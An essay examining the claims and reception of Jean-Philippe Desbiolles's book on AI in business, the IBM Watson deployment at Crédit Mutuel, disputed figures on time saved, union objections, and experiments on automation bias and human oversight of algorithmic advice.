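# Jean-Philippe Desbiolles's "L'IA sera ce que tu en feras": claims and reception

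## The book, its author and its argument

*L'IA sera ce que tu en feras* ("AI will be what you make of it") is a French business book about artificial intelligence by Jean-Philippe Desbiolles, an executive at IBM. Dunod published it in August 2019 with the subtitle *Les 10 règles d'or de l'intelligence artificielle* ("The 10 golden rules of artificial intelligence"). The 145-page book is aimed at managers. Desbiolles argues that the effects of AI depend on the people who build, train, supervise and use the systems.

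Damien Gromier wrote the preface. He is chief executive of Startup Inside, the group behind the conferences AI for Health, AI for Finance and AI for Industry, according to its 2022 speaker page, *Damien Gromier*. He also co-founded France is AI, an initiative of the association France Digitale, and was founding vice-president of Impact AI, an association that works on AI ethics. Desbiolles and Gromier therefore both had a professional stake in companies adopting AI, though Gromier had also spent time on how they should do it.

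According to Dunod's summary, Desbiolles is tired of hearing some people call AI all-powerful and others call it stupid. He complains that people theorise when they should be doing, think about data but forget about learning, and expect magic from systems whose performance depends on how people use them. Dunod advertises ten simple rules drawn from concrete examples, but its summary does not list them.

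Desbiolles had laid out the reasoning behind the title six months earlier in *Finance and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which appeared in February 2019 in a special issue of *Réalités industrielles*, part of the French journal *Annales des Mines*. He wrote there that AI will be what *we* make of it, and the book's title changes "we" to "you".

### An IBM career

According to a biography in the same issue of Annales des Mines (2019), Desbiolles had twenty years' experience at IBM by then. He had helped to create the Watson Group, the company's AI division, and had run Watson in Singapore for three years, covering South-East Asia. He then spent more than two years in New York in charge of Watson's banking business worldwide. Around 2016 he returned to France to set up a team that sold and carried out AI projects for companies of every kind, and it grew to more than 800 people. Its clients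 included the banks Crédit Mutuel and Orange Bank, the insurer Generali and the telecoms company Bouygues. *Forbes* magazine called him the "French Doctor Watson".

He also contributed to the economy ministry's report *France Intelligence artificielle*, spoke at parliamentary forums and reported on AI's effects on work and skills for a European advisory body. Later he ran the Crédit Mutuel account at IBM France, and IBM then put him in charge of developing its AI business across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to KEDGE BS Alumni's *Jean philippe desbiolles*, a profile from his old business school. His second book, on whether humans or AI will decide the future, came out in March 2023.

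Desbiolles knew large AI projects firsthand and earned his living from them. His financial interest shows in the article's notes, where three of the five references lead to IBM: a research project on machines that debate, an IBM survey and a company blog post about an IBM product. The article cites the survey's finding that 60% of decision-makers named a lack of trust and transparency as the main obstacle to deploying AI, and it presents the product as the solution. Desbiolles says it is now possible to identify and correct the biases in AI "in real time", but he offers no test of that claim.

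IBM had made much of the book's argument before the book appeared. In November 2017 its research arm, the IBM Institute for Business Value, published *The client at the heart of transformation*, a paper on banking that lists Desbiolles first of its two named experts. The paper describes the move from a "coding world" to a "learning world" and advises getting past pilot projects. This does not make the argument wrong, but readers are getting a company's sales case along with one practitioner's experience, and the two are hard to separate.

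### From programmed rules to learned answers

Desbiolles begins his argument by describing AI as a shift from programming to learning, and therefore from a deterministic world to a probabilistic one.

Suppose a bank wants to sort its customers' emails by intent, meaning what the customer is requesting, such as a transfer or a block on a card. In the older approach, a programmer writes rules, such as sending any message that contains both "card" and "stolen" to the card desk. The program does the same thing every time, but it misses a customer who writes that somebody took her wallet. To build a learning system, staff collect thousands of past emails and label each one with its intent. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until its output matches the labels as often as possible. For a new email, the model returns a probability for each intent, perhaps 85%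 for blocking a card and 10% for a complaint. It can recognize the wallet email without a programmer having anticipated that word. However, its answer is not guaranteed to be right, and someone has to decide what the bank does when the probability is 85% and when it is 55%.

The system Desbiolles had in mind was Watson, which IBM built to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show full of puns and trick clues. In February 2011 it beat the champions Brad Rutter and Ken Jennings. *Artificial intelligence will not replace advice*, Insurance Portal's report of a talk Desbiolles gave to Quebec's financial regulator, explains that Watson played without an internet connection, using a large stock of text to generate several possible responses to each clue. It ranked them by how likely each was to be correct and answered in about three seconds. IBM later used the name as a brand for a range of language-processing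 and machine-learning products. *Les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle*, on the French technology blog Opinions Libres, discusses Watson under the heading of marketing, as a feat of both engineering and salesmanship.

Desbiolles told the Quebec audience that "Watson is not programmed", which is too strong. Engineers write a great deal of code for any such system, although it learns the part that turns an input into an answer. A worse example was his claim that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used machine learning and had learned to beat him from his earlier wins against it. Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions at high speed. Its engineers drew any lessons from the earlier defeat themselves, and they tuned its scoring formula largely by hand.

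The distinction holds despite the bad example, and the second step of the argument follows from it. If nobody writes a system's rules, Desbiolles argues, the system must get its competence from people, who pass on their *savoirs* (knowledge), *savoir-faire* (know-how or expertise) and *savoir-être* (manner, emotions and personality). Earlier, in Quebec, he had said that Watson could acquire knowledge and know-how but could not learn how to conduct itself, as Insurance Portal reported. The later article includes *savoir-être* among the things that people pass to machines, but a few pages on it counts empathy among the areas where people easily beat machines. Desbiolles comes closest to reconciling the two when he remarks that the handling of feelings was still at an early stage, with tools that could detect the tone of a conversation and not much more.

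His third step is that results depend on training and use. He likened Watson to a child with a limitless memory who learns fast and never lies. A poor education, he argued, will produce bad behaviour, so it matters a great deal who does the teaching. In a bank, account managers teach the system by telling it which of its answers are correct. The teaching never ends, because the system needs new examples to keep improving.

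The comparison with a child makes the point vivid but obscures a difference. Unlike a child, who can ask why, a statistical model reproduces the pattern in its examples, including any prejudice or sloppy habit that the account managers bring to the job. Even if it "never lies", it can still make confident errors. This account supports Desbiolles's conclusion that training matters, perhaps better than his own does.

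### Four jobs for people

Desbiolles rejects the phrase "artificial intelligence" in favour of "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that informs a person's judgement rather than replacing it. In his account, the system gives the answer it rates as most probable, along with the facts behind it, and the person uses critical sense and free will to decide. A financial adviser, for example, could explain to a customer why product A may suit her better than product B. Desbiolles predicts that this will end the old practice of pushing products at customers, which he blames for their distrust of banks.

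To support this picture, Desbiolles writes that about 80% of data is unstructured (video, sound, handwriting) and that firms had until then left it aside. He also claims that an AI system can take in and understand a two-hundred-page compliance file in minutes, while an employee needs hours. He doesn't name the system or the file, and he gives no error rate for either the system or the employee, so the comparison covers only speed.

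In the summary of the book, Dunod condenses the human side of the argument into four roles. People are the creators of AI systems, their trainers, their supervisors and their final beneficiaries. Desbiolles's other texts give the roles some content:

| Role | What it involves | Who fills it in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Deciding what the system is for and building it | The supplier's engineers and the bank's own technical staff |
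| Trainer | Supplying examples and marking answers right or wrong | Advisers and account managers |
| Supervisor | Monitoring how the system learns and correcting it | The project team and its managers |
| Beneficiary | Getting better service or better support at work | Customers and advisers |

The roles are a useful correction to talk of AI as a force of nature, since a person can perform each of them well or badly. But two of them, "creator" and "beneficiary", are weaker than they look. In the same article in which he puts humans at the centre, Desbiolles welcomes an IBM tool that lets neural networks (the kind of model behind most current AI) create other neural networks, as a remedy for the shortage of data scientists. People still choose the purpose and the data, but the tool leaves the creator with less to do. "Beneficiary" assumes that AI benefits the people it affects, so the list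 has no role for a customer whose loan application goes wrong because of a bad prediction.

### Advice to firms

Desbiolles concludes that companies should stop running isolated proofs of concept, which are small trials meant to show that a technology works before it goes into general use. Banks ran many of them in the 2010s. He says clients now want AI at scale, in their business models, their customer relations and their processes from end to end. For that they need to put AI projects into service faster and cut the cost of each additional project, and in his view one-off trials achieve neither. The reasoning is presumably that if every department starts from nothing, the tenth project costs about as much as the first, but the cost falls if the second project can reuse the first one's trained language model, its connections to the bank's systems and its staff.

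His alternative is what he calls a Cognitive Factory, a permanent shared team that builds AI tools for the whole company. Crédit Mutuel set one up with IBM. The article gives it four pillars:

- common methods, applied across departments
- tools and components that a large group can deploy and copy
- continuous improvement of all projects together, so that one trained system can serve several uses and channels
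- a personnel side, covering change management and the recruitment, training and retention of people with new skills

A customer could fairly object that a proof of concept is also the cheapest way to find out that a tool does not work. A bank that goes straight to a shared factory with its supplier commits money and staff before it knows whether the tool works, and the supplier gains a long contract. Desbiolles writes that "we" build these factories jointly with clients, so he is describing something that IBM sells. His economics may still be right, but they apply to tools that have already passed some test.

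The fourth pillar gets the most attention in the rest of the article. Desbiolles writes that people have philosophical, ethical and human fears about AI, and that firms need to manage the change so that as many employees as possible adopt the systems and make them their own. He sees education as the other obstacle, because European schools concentrate on knowledge and calculation, where machines have clearly overtaken people, and neglect teamwork, critical thinking and empathy, where people are far ahead. He wants people to combine both kinds of skill and retrain throughout their working lives.

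Desbiolles's account of human reluctance to change fits badly with the rest of his argument. He says AI systems make recommendations that people would not have thought of, because people are limited by what they know and by this "very human" reluctance. That will sometimes be true, but an adviser who turns down a recommendation may be using the critical sense that augmented intelligence is supposed to leave room for, rather than resisting change. A manager who has learned to see refusal as an obstacle will have trouble telling the two apart.

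Desbiolles closes with three lessons. The first is that AI is anything but magic, because supervising its learning and getting people to adopt it take a lot of work. This is in tension with the 2017 paper from the IBM Institute for Business Value, which advises banks to give their system a name and a personality so that users form an emotional bond with it. The second lesson is that the more people use an AI, the better it becomes. This is half true, because use improves a system only if someone records and corrects its mistakes and retrains the model. A system that learns from careless corrections can get worse, as Desbiolles's remarks about a poor education imply. This lesson also suits a supplier best of the three. The third is that all the rules for living and working with machines need rethinking, with education and continuing training as priorities.

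### "You", "we" and what is left to choose

After the lessons, Desbiolles writes the sentence that gave the book its title, then qualifies it by saying that nothing is inevitable except that AI will be everywhere, for all of us. In his view, people can decide how they adopt AI, but not whether to. He reasons that AI, like steam, electricity and the internet, is what economists call a general-purpose technology, which changes everything for everyone. He might say that nobody voted on whether to adopt electricity, and that a bank that waits for a vote on AI will fall behind.

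French critics of technology have attacked this framing, though they weren't targeting Desbiolles. In *« ChatGPT, c'est juste un outil ! »*, Lefebvre disputes the common claim that everything depends on how people use AI. He argues that AI is part of a larger technical system, and that adopting it changes society whatever any single user intends. The writer of Pièces et main d'œuvre's *À propos de l'IA* objects more bluntly that the debate allows questions about how to apply AI but treats "for or against?" as unthinkable, and argues that accepting those terms means giving up the fight before it starts.

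The objection only partly applies to Desbiolles. His forecast that AI will be everywhere does not rule out refusing to use it for particular tasks, such as a bank's credit decisions. But he gives no advice in the article on when to refuse. It also matters that his job was to bring about the omnipresence he forecast.

In the title, Desbiolles uses *tu*, the familiar singular "you", to tell one reader that the outcome is up to them. In the article he writes *nous*, "we", and Dunod's summary also ends with *nous*, in the statement that it is up to us to set the rules of the game. *Tu* suits a book meant to get managers to act, but it places a lot of responsibility on one person, who in most companies didn't choose the system, the supplier or the data.

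With *nous* ("we"), Desbiolles spreads the burden over a group that changes during the article. The "we" who thought their jobs were safe are skilled service workers. The "we" who build Cognitive Factories are IBM and its clients. The "we" who put ready-made neural networks on the market are IBM alone, and by the last paragraph "we" means everyone.

A bank adviser might pass on a wrong answer about a savings product because the system suggested it. On the *tu* reading, the adviser is at fault for not checking. On the broadest *nous* reading, everyone shares the fault, so in practice no one has to answer for it. The deployer (the organisation that put the system to use, here the bank) and the company that supplied the system fall between these two readings. They decided how much training the system got, how much time the adviser had to check its answers, and whether anyone would hear about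 the mistake.

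## What the Crédit Mutuel project showed

The project at Crédit Mutuel, a French cooperative bank that also owns the CIC branch network, has the fullest public record of any project connected with Desbiolles. Most of the detail comes from Frantz Rublé, who chaired Euro-Information, the group's IT company. Rublé had every reason to present his own project well, but his *La mise en place du cognitif au sein du Crédit Mutuel* (2018) includes limits and failure rates that are missing from IBM's publicity.

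Desbiolles's role in the project is clearer for the later years than for the start. Rublé does not name Desbiolles, who was probably still in New York when the bank signed its contract. By June 2024 he was IBM's managing director for the account, according to a press release from Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale (2024), which includes most of the bank's regional federations. He did not mention Crédit Mutuel in his 2019 case for Cognitive Factories, but the project is still a fair test of his advice because the bank did much of what he recommends.

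### From IBM's offer to the branches

In May 2015 IBM, which had worked with Crédit Mutuel for 55 years, proposed working together on a French version of Watson. It showed the bank examples from around the world, and the medical ones, especially in cancer care, persuaded the bank. In those examples Watson listed possible treatments, each with a confidence score, and the doctor, who knew the patient, made the decision. By the end of June the bank had chosen to go ahead. A joint team spent the last quarter of the year studying what the technology could and could not do, and chose three uses for it. The bank gave its final agreement on 29 December 2015.

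Later events undermined the medical examples. IBM sold the assets of its Watson Health subsidiary to the investment firm Francisco Partners in January 2022. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *IBM a vendu Watson Health pour 1 milliard de dollars* (2022) traces the failure partly to reports in 2018 that some of Watson's recommendations were dangerous for patients. This doesn't discredit the bank's tools, which handle routine requests where an adviser can usually catch a bad suggestion easily. But the bank had borrowed from a product that later failed. The design it borrowed, in which a person decides whether to accept the machine's suggestions, was sensible, but a supplier's demonstration was poor evidence that the product worked.

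After building the tools in 2016, the bank tested them with 150 advisers in 20 branches, as Retail Banker International reported, and rolled them out to 20,000 advisers in the first half of 2017. Rublé counts 2,800 branches, while Finextra's *Crédit Mutuel rolls out IBM Watson across branch network* gives 5,000. Neither source explains the difference.

The Cognitive Factory came after these first tools. Rublé describes it as an in-house team of about sixty people that the bank set up to find new uses and speed up projects. FinTech Futures' *Crédit Mutuel turns to IBM for major digital revamp* reports that it had 100 people when IBM and the bank formally opened it in May 2018. A blog post that IBM published during the COVID-19 pandemic gives a figure of more than 150.

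In that post the factory's leader, Laurent Prud'hon, says the bank decided against small proofs of concept: "We said it will work, it has to work." Desbiolles gives the same advice, which the order of events only partly supports. The bank committed itself to IBM before the pilot, but it also spent months studying the technology's limits, tested the tools with working advisers before giving them to everyone, and built the permanent team only once it had earlier work to build on. The 2017 projects reused the methods and infrastructure of 2016, which fits Desbiolles's claim that the marginal cost of new tools falls. That claim is plausible but unproven, because neither company has published what each new tool cost.

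### What the tools do

When Rublé wrote, advisers were receiving more than 300,000 customer emails a day. The email analyser works inside their ordinary email program. If a customer writes that she needs to move €500 to her son's account by tonight, the software checks the message against a list of frequent requests and detects the intent, a transfer. It also estimates urgency. Some intents are urgent by nature, such as blocking a stolen card, while in other messages the customer's wording indicates the urgency.

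A bar in the email program then offers a link to the bank's transfer application. If the email states the details clearly, the software fills in some of the fields. It also proposes a reply from the bank's library of standard answers, with the customer's name already in it. Advisers used to open a separate program and search a long list of templates. The adviser checks the details and the reply, then decides whether to approve the transfer.

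The virtual assistants help advisers look things up. Advisers ran tens of millions of keyword searches a year on the bank's internal library of 52,000 documents. An adviser whose customer asked "Can my son drive my car?" had to know that the right keywords were "occasional driver". The assistant accepts the question in ordinary words, asks for missing details and returns a single answer. If the question is too complicated, the adviser can pass it to a support desk. The bank built one assistant for property insurance and another for savings, then started on consumer credit, health insurance and personal insurance. Customers had no direct access to any of them.

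### The work behind them

Watson came with no data except what it needed to handle French. The team first had to build a dictionary of about a thousand concepts, described through some 4,000 language patterns, each attached to an intent. Labelling emails required knowledge of the bank's business, so its experts read 10,000 anonymised emails, about a thirtieth of one day's mail, and labelled each with an intent and a degree of urgency. The team then trained the system on the most common requests.

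For the assistants, the bank collected several thousand questions from its advisers. InFOs' *Watson ou l’intelligence artificielle au service du business !* (2016), a leaflet from the union Force Ouvrière, reproduces the instructions. Over three weeks, staff were to write down anonymously, in full sentences and everyday language, the questions they asked colleagues, the search engine or the support desks. Experts sorted the questions, set up the dialogues and found the paragraph that answered each question.

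In 40% of cases they also had to improve the documents, partly because specialists had written them and advisers are generalists. Clearer documents would have helped advisers with any search tool, so some of the improvement in the bank's later comparisons of the assistants with the old search engine may not have come from AI.

All this labour supports Desbiolles's lesson that AI is anything but magic. Rublé says that training took several months of the experts' time, that the work continued after the rollout, and that it created permanent new jobs. The labour fits less well with Desbiolles's sharp distinction between programming and learning. A dictionary of 4,000 patterns and dialogues configured by hand look much like traditional rule-writing, with some learning added. Rublé adds that such an investment was worthwhile for a bank with 300,000 emails a day but would not suit every setting.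 A manager at a smaller firm could easily miss that condition in Desbiolles's general advice.

### Two experts, one email

Rublé reports that the assistants gave a satisfactory answer about two-thirds of the time. He says this was well above the old search engine's rate, though he doesn't give that rate or say who judged the answers. More than 80% of users were satisfied. The two figures are compatible because advisers may like a tool that fails about a third of the time if they can tell when it has failed.

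He gives no accuracy rate for the email analyser, but he reports a test in which two of the bank's experts read the same messages under the same conditions as the software and disagreed on one in five. An expert marked against a colleague's reading would therefore score only about 80%, and software trained on such readings can't be expected to do much better. Rublé concluded that fully automating customer requests did not seem feasible at the time. He also noted that the analyser missed irony and threats and did not take an email's context into account.

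That test supports keeping a person in charge better than anything in Desbiolles's article does. The experts in the test had only the text, as the software did. An adviser may also remember a phone call with the customer last week, and if not, she can call and ask. Her advantage is this extra information, which she can use only if she has time.

### Why the bank stopped the system learning by itself

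Desbiolles's second lesson, that an AI improves the more people use it, needs correcting. Advisers at Crédit Mutuel could send positive or negative feedback on the tools' answers, but the tools did not learn from it automatically. Experts reviewed the comments and decided what to change. Rublé stresses that this was the bank's choice and not a technical limit.

He gives urgency as an example. Each of the 20,000 advisers has their own idea of what is urgent, so a system that learned directly from all of them would never reach a single answer. He also mentions experiments at other companies in which internet users taught a system to reply improperly. The best-known case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users got to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016.

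The bank keeps adding products and changing its documents, so without the experts' work the assistants would have got worse, however much advisers used them. The safest lesson for a company buying such assistants to take from Desbiolles is to budget for experts' time.

There is also evidence that cause ran in the other direction, with improvements to Watson leading advisers to use it more. According to IBM's October 2023 case study, *Expert service, 60% faster*, the bank had to keep reminding advisers to use Watson instead of the older systems they were comfortable with, and use rose as Watson improved and became easier to use. Some of the early hesitation was probably sound judgement about a tool that failed a third of the time.

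Rublé closes his account with seven lessons:

1. Training takes months of expert work and never really ends.
2. The tools perform well enough to satisfy users.
3. Companies should avoid the phrase "artificial intelligence", which causes needless worry and inflated hopes.
4. Management must reassure staff, because the assistants answer only simple, recurring questions.
5. The technology is a partial answer to a company's digital problems and requires changes in how people work together.
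6. Employees need training and support to change their habits, which takes time.
7. The project needs active backing from the top of the company.

Most of these would fit in Desbiolles's article, and both men dislike the word "artificial". But Desbiolles credits the systems with understanding, while Rublé insists that the machine does not understand and simply reproduces a set of examples people gave it. Rublé claims less for the systems, and his description better explains the failures he reports.

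### Sixty per cent of what?

Rublé writes that in 60% of cases advisers found the right answer faster with the new tools than with the old search engine. IBM's case study says advisers could answer customers' questions 60% faster. These are different claims. A 60% cut in time would shorten a five-minute search to two minutes. "Faster in 60% of cases" could mean saving ten seconds in each of those cases and saving no time, or even losing some, in the other 40%.

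A version of IBM's figure is older than Rublé's article, so IBM did not simply misquote him. In 2017 Finextra reported that users found the right answers to "most" of their questions more than 60% faster. Perhaps the pilot produced both numbers, but if searches became 60% shorter in 60% of cases and stayed the same in the rest, the average saving would be 36%. Rublé's wording is safer to rely on, since his company ran the tools and he had little reason to understate their benefits. In an internal survey from the same pilot, 94% of respondents said they would recommend the assistant to colleagues and 87% said the same of the email analyser. The survey measures whether a small group of testers liked the tools, which matters for adoption, but not how often the answers were right.

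The claims about time saved differ even more. In its pandemic-era post, IBM says the email analyser saved over two minutes per email, on 7 million emails a month. At two minutes each, that is 2.8 million hours a year, or about 400,000 seven-hour working days. The table compares this with the two other published figures and lists the number of advisers each source gives.

| Source and date | Claim | Seven-hour days a year | Days per adviser |
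|---|---|---|---|
| FinTech Futures, May 2018 | 200,000 working days to reassign | 200,000 | 10 (of 20,000 advisers) |
| IBM, during the pandemic | Over 2 minutes on each of 7 million emails a month | about 400,000 | 13 (of 30,000 advisers) |
| Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale, for 2023 | Nearly 1 million hours freed | about 143,000 | 6 (of 25,000 advisers) |

A detail in IBM's case study may reconcile the first two rows: Watson can help with 50% of the bank's daily emails, and saving two minutes on half the messages gives 200,000 days. The bank's figure for 2023 is lower still, even though it covers all the AI its advisers used and not only the email analyser. It works out at about eleven minutes per adviser per working day. The sources may not all count the same parts of the group, but that could hardly explain a gap of almost two-thirds between the last two rows.

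Multiplying the minutes saved per email by the number of emails also assumes that the software saves time on every message, even a customer's thank-you note, and that advisers can use scattered two-minute gaps productively. The calculation leaves out the time advisers lose when the software is wrong. It also leaves out the work of the people who maintain the tools, though 150 people working 210 days a year put in about 31,500 days, well below even the lowest of the three claims.

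The financial return is harder to judge. The union leaflet put the investment at more than €20 million for 2016 and quoted Michel Lucas, the group's long-time head, as estimating several hundred million over the following years. If an adviser's day costs the bank €250, a round figure assumed only for illustration, the 2023 saving is worth about €36 million a year. The bank could slowly recover its investment at that rate.

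All of these figures come from the bank or its supplier. IBM describes its client examples in small print as illustrations of results that clients "may have achieved". The tools probably saved advisers some time, as the bank's lower figure for 2023 suggests, but how much is uncertain.

### The union's objections

Force Ouvrière raised its objections in a leaflet in March 2016, before any adviser had the tools. Its main fear was for jobs, and it cited sweeping forecasts, including the computer scientist Moshe Vardi's warning that AI could put more than half of humanity out of work within thirty years. It also made a more specific complaint about the bank, that the slides management had shown to the works councils set no limits on what Watson would do. The union imagined that Watson could end up recommending a savings plan to a customer online, opening it and setting up the transfers. It reproduced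 the request for training questions under the heading "Watson needs you!" and ended the leaflet by asking whether staff needed Watson.

The union also wrote that Watson could simply use the bank's existing databases and that it grew more intelligent with practice. Rublé's account contradicts both points. Desbiolles shared the second belief, which made a good sales argument and frightened the union for the same reason. The bank's own engineers did not act on it.

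Rublé's article does not mention the leaflet, but it gives the bank's general answer, which is that the technology assists employees and does not replace them. The English version, *The introduction of cognitive technology at Crédit Mutuel* (2018), describes the adviser as "the only decision-maker for all actions". IBM's case study confirms that employees asked whether AI would take their jobs and that the bank had to persuade them it would not.

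Mass job losses have not followed. The group gave its workforce as 77,000 in mid-2024 and 80,215 in its March 2026 report, while its sales outlets fell from more than 4,300 to 4,085. But the workforce total includes foreign subsidiaries, so it is weak evidence about branch jobs and weaker evidence about what the work is like. Gallerne, Le Gauche and colleagues (2018) expected AI to affect employment in bank branches in particular. Solidaires (2026), a union federation, accuses banks and insurers of rushing into AI with no regard for jobs or working conditions, and questions whether it saves time at all. Neither text measures what happened to Crédit Mutuel's advisers.

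### From suggested replies to generative AI

The bank has since moved to generative AI, which writes new text, whereas the 2017 analyser picked a reply from a library. In June 2024 it announced 35 new uses, built partly on watsonx, IBM's successor to the Watson range. The early ones included summarising documents, transcribing meetings, drafting replies to customers' emails and helping with advisers' questions. By February 2026, 35,000 employees were using generative AI every day, according to Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale's *Résultats au 31 décembre 2025* (2026).

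The adviser has to check every sentence of a generated reply, because nobody at the bank has approved the text in advance. With a library reply, she only had to check that the software had picked the right template.

The bank has also written down some of the limits the union had found missing. It adopted an ethics charter for AI in 2024, and Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale's *Rapport du comité de mission* (2026) says that humans always have the last word. The report also promises that customers can turn to an adviser if an AI-automated operation goes wrong. This promise is weaker than Rublé's. In 2018 the adviser decided every action, but the new wording allows operations to run without an adviser until a customer reports a problem.

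The same report states that 100% of AI projects have human supervision. A footnote limits this to a sample of projects in use or under way, and the evidence comes from a questionnaire that project teams must fill in. The auditor KPMG gave the report limited assurance, meaning that it found no significant anomaly in its checks. The percentage shows that each sampled project has a procedure for human oversight, but it does not measure how often the people in those procedures notice a wrong answer.

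## Whether people stay in charge when AI advises them

Crédit Mutuel reports having a procedure for human oversight in every AI project, but the people in such procedures may not decide very much. Desbiolles gave his own account of who decides in a talk to the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), Quebec's financial regulator. Insurance Portal dates the talk only to "last November". The year was probably 2014 or 2015, because he was then working in the Watson Group, which IBM set up in January 2014, and he returned to France around 2016.

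He had come to reassure financial advisers that Watson would not replace them. People accept some risks and refuse others, he said, and that choice is very personal. Watson could supply all the evidence for a position, but the adviser and the client would still make the decision. He added that Watson knows what it does not know, presumably meaning that it attaches a probability to each answer, so an adviser can see which answers are uncertain.

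Desbiolles is right about risk. A model can estimate how likely a fund is to lose a fifth of its value, but it can't determine whether a retired customer should accept that chance. Much of an adviser's work, though, involves questions with correct answers, such as whether a policy covers a son who borrows the car. Her final say on these questions is worth little unless she can recognise a wrong answer. The probabilities the model gives for its answers help her only if they are accurate, meaning that about 80% of the answers rated 80% are right.

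Desbiolles told the same audience that Watson needs educating like a child. If so, advisers must spend a great deal of time with it, and the people who teach it also check its answers. They will catch random slips much better than mistakes they share. For example, if account managers share a mistaken belief about the penalty for closing a savings plan early, they will teach it to the system and then approve it when the system repeats it.

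Clients may decide without a human adviser present. Insurance Portal's *Artificial intelligence will force advisors to prove their value* cites a survey for the AMF that found 23% of Quebecers had used AI in the previous year to learn about managing their money.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Much of the early research on it took place in aircraft cockpits. The bias leads to two kinds of error. A bank adviser makes an error of commission if she sends the software's suggested reply even though the customer's email plainly asks for something else. She makes an error of omission if she leaves an urgent email until tomorrow because the software did not flag it. Errors of omission are harder to prevent because nothing on her screen prompts her to check.

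Desbiolles's safeguard is for the system to show the facts behind its answer so that the person can judge them. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes a field experiment relevant to this safeguard. Jacqueline Lane and her colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. They had 72 experts and 156 other screeners judge 48 entries to a health competition. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

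Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Adding written reasons to the AI's advice made them 12 percentage points more likely to follow it on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective criteria.

This is awkward for Desbiolles, because the explanations moved people towards the machine's view in the area he reserves for personal judgement. It does not prove that the reasons misled anyone, since subjective criteria have no correct answers to check against and the reasons may have been good. But an explanation can persuade people without informing their decision, and they may not be able to tell when this has happened.

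Léonard Boussioux, who worked on that research, says in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that people and AI together do not always outperform either one alone. He still favours leaving the final decision to people, with AI guiding them through their thinking.

In an experimental study, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) start from the observation that some people try to work out the reasoning behind an unexpected suggestion, while others accept or reject it blindly. Di Prisco explains in IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* that the reaction depends on people's existing mental frames, which shape the outcomes they find plausible. A bank therefore can't count on an unexpected suggestion to make people check it, or treat every rejection as critical thinking.

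### William T. on the *Titanic*

Desbiolles took up this problem in his second book, *Humain ou IA ?* (Desbiolles and Colombet, 2023). It opens with William T., a 39-year-old man travelling alone in second class on the *Titanic*, and the question of whether he survived. The question comes from an experiment with 150 people and an AI, designed to find out how people decide when an algorithm gives them a recommendation. According to the publisher's summary, the experiment supports combining people and AI over setting them against each other, but the summary gives no figures.

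The figures probably come from an IBM study by Thomas Baudel and colleagues. Grégoire Colombet, the book's co-author, also worked at IBM. According to Kaleky's *IBM's Breakthrough in AI-Human Collaboration* (2023), Colombet worked with a colleague called Thomas before the pandemic to compare people, AI and the two together. The work became a product, IBM AI Decision Coordination, and Colombet ran the division that sold it. Baudel was its chief technology officer and used the same *Titanic* task.

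Participants see a passenger's details and say whether that person lived. Most women in first and second class survived, and most men in second and third class died. Participants then see an algorithm's answer, which sometimes goes against this pattern, such as when it indicates that a man in third class survived. They can follow it or not.

*Addressing Cognitive Biases in Augmented Business Decision Systems* (2020) reports that people working alone were right 72% of the time. With advice from an algorithm that was right 75% of the time, they were right 76% of the time. But when the algorithm was wrong, its advice made people's decisions 5% worse.

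The gain over the algorithm was very small. In AFIA's *ObjectivAIze* (2021), a set of IBM slides on the study, the 95% confidence interval for people with advice runs from 75.3% to 76.8%, so its lower end is barely above the algorithm's own 75%. When the algorithm was right 80% of the time, people with its advice did about 2% worse than it did, or roughly 78%. On the standard list of 1,309 passengers, guessing that every woman lived and every man died is also right 78% of the time. Unless the researchers picked unusually hard cases, people advised by the 75% algorithm did slightly worse than this rule.

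It is hard for people to improve on an algorithm's answers, because every correct answer they overrule cancels out an error they catch. Suppose an algorithm is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Someone who always accepts its answer also gets 75 right. If she wrongly overrules it in 10 cases, she has to catch more than 10 of its 25 errors to do better. If the algorithm is right in 90 cases, the same 10 wrong overrulings leave her no better off even if she catches all 10 of its errors. As the system improves, she has to be more selective about overruling it, and she gets less practice at finding its mistakes.

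The IBM team also varied how the advice appeared. In one version, people saw the recommendation only if they asked for it. In another, they had to acknowledge it, and in a third, they were reminded that it was right 75% of the time. Accuracy stayed between 76.2% and 76.6%, but people who had to ask for the advice were better at resisting wrong recommendations, probably because they formed their own view first. A bank could make this change at little cost.

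A different experiment suggests that design can do more than this. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) used a simulated hiring task to compare ordinary predictions with recommendations designed around how people respond to them. People given ordinary predictions did no better than people or the algorithm alone. With the best redesigned version, they were correct more than 81% of the time, significantly more often than either alone. Participants varied, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so an average gain doesn't mean that each person improved. Even so, the people who design the advice can clearly affect how well others judge it.

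All this partly revises the 2019 view. In his article that year, Desbiolles assumed that people would use their critical sense and free will. Four years later, he and Colombet treated an algorithm's effect on human decisions as something to measure, and looked for the conditions and limits of working with one. He still preferred people and AI working together. The IBM figures support this preference when the algorithm is slightly better than the people using it, but the 80% result counts against it.

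### Sixteen seconds per alert

Baudel (2023) goes further than Desbiolles did in Quebec. *In-the-loop / On-the-loop*, his talk to people in finance, includes a slide about cases "where the human is one too many". Drawing on his own work and other studies, he puts the useful range for advice at an accuracy of about 70% to 80%. He says that less accurate advice does harm, and that when advice is more accurate than this, human intervention does harm in some tasks.

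Those thresholds would need testing in a bank branch before anyone applied them there, because they depend on how good the people are and what else they know. The *Titanic* participants had little more than a few facts about a passenger, whereas a bank adviser can phone her customer. The talk also promoted IBM's method for measuring such things.

His example from practice casts more doubt on the idea that a person decides. A financial institution handles 1.5 million transactions a day, and fixed rules flag 50,000 of them as possible fraud, money laundering or sanctions breaches. Analysts spend 16 seconds on each alert and dismiss about 90%. They spend around 20 minutes on each of the remaining 5,000, investigate about 100 in depth and find three or four real frauds. With machine learning, the software discards 30% of the alerts and sends 6% straight to the next stage, so first-stage analysts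 have 36% fewer to review.

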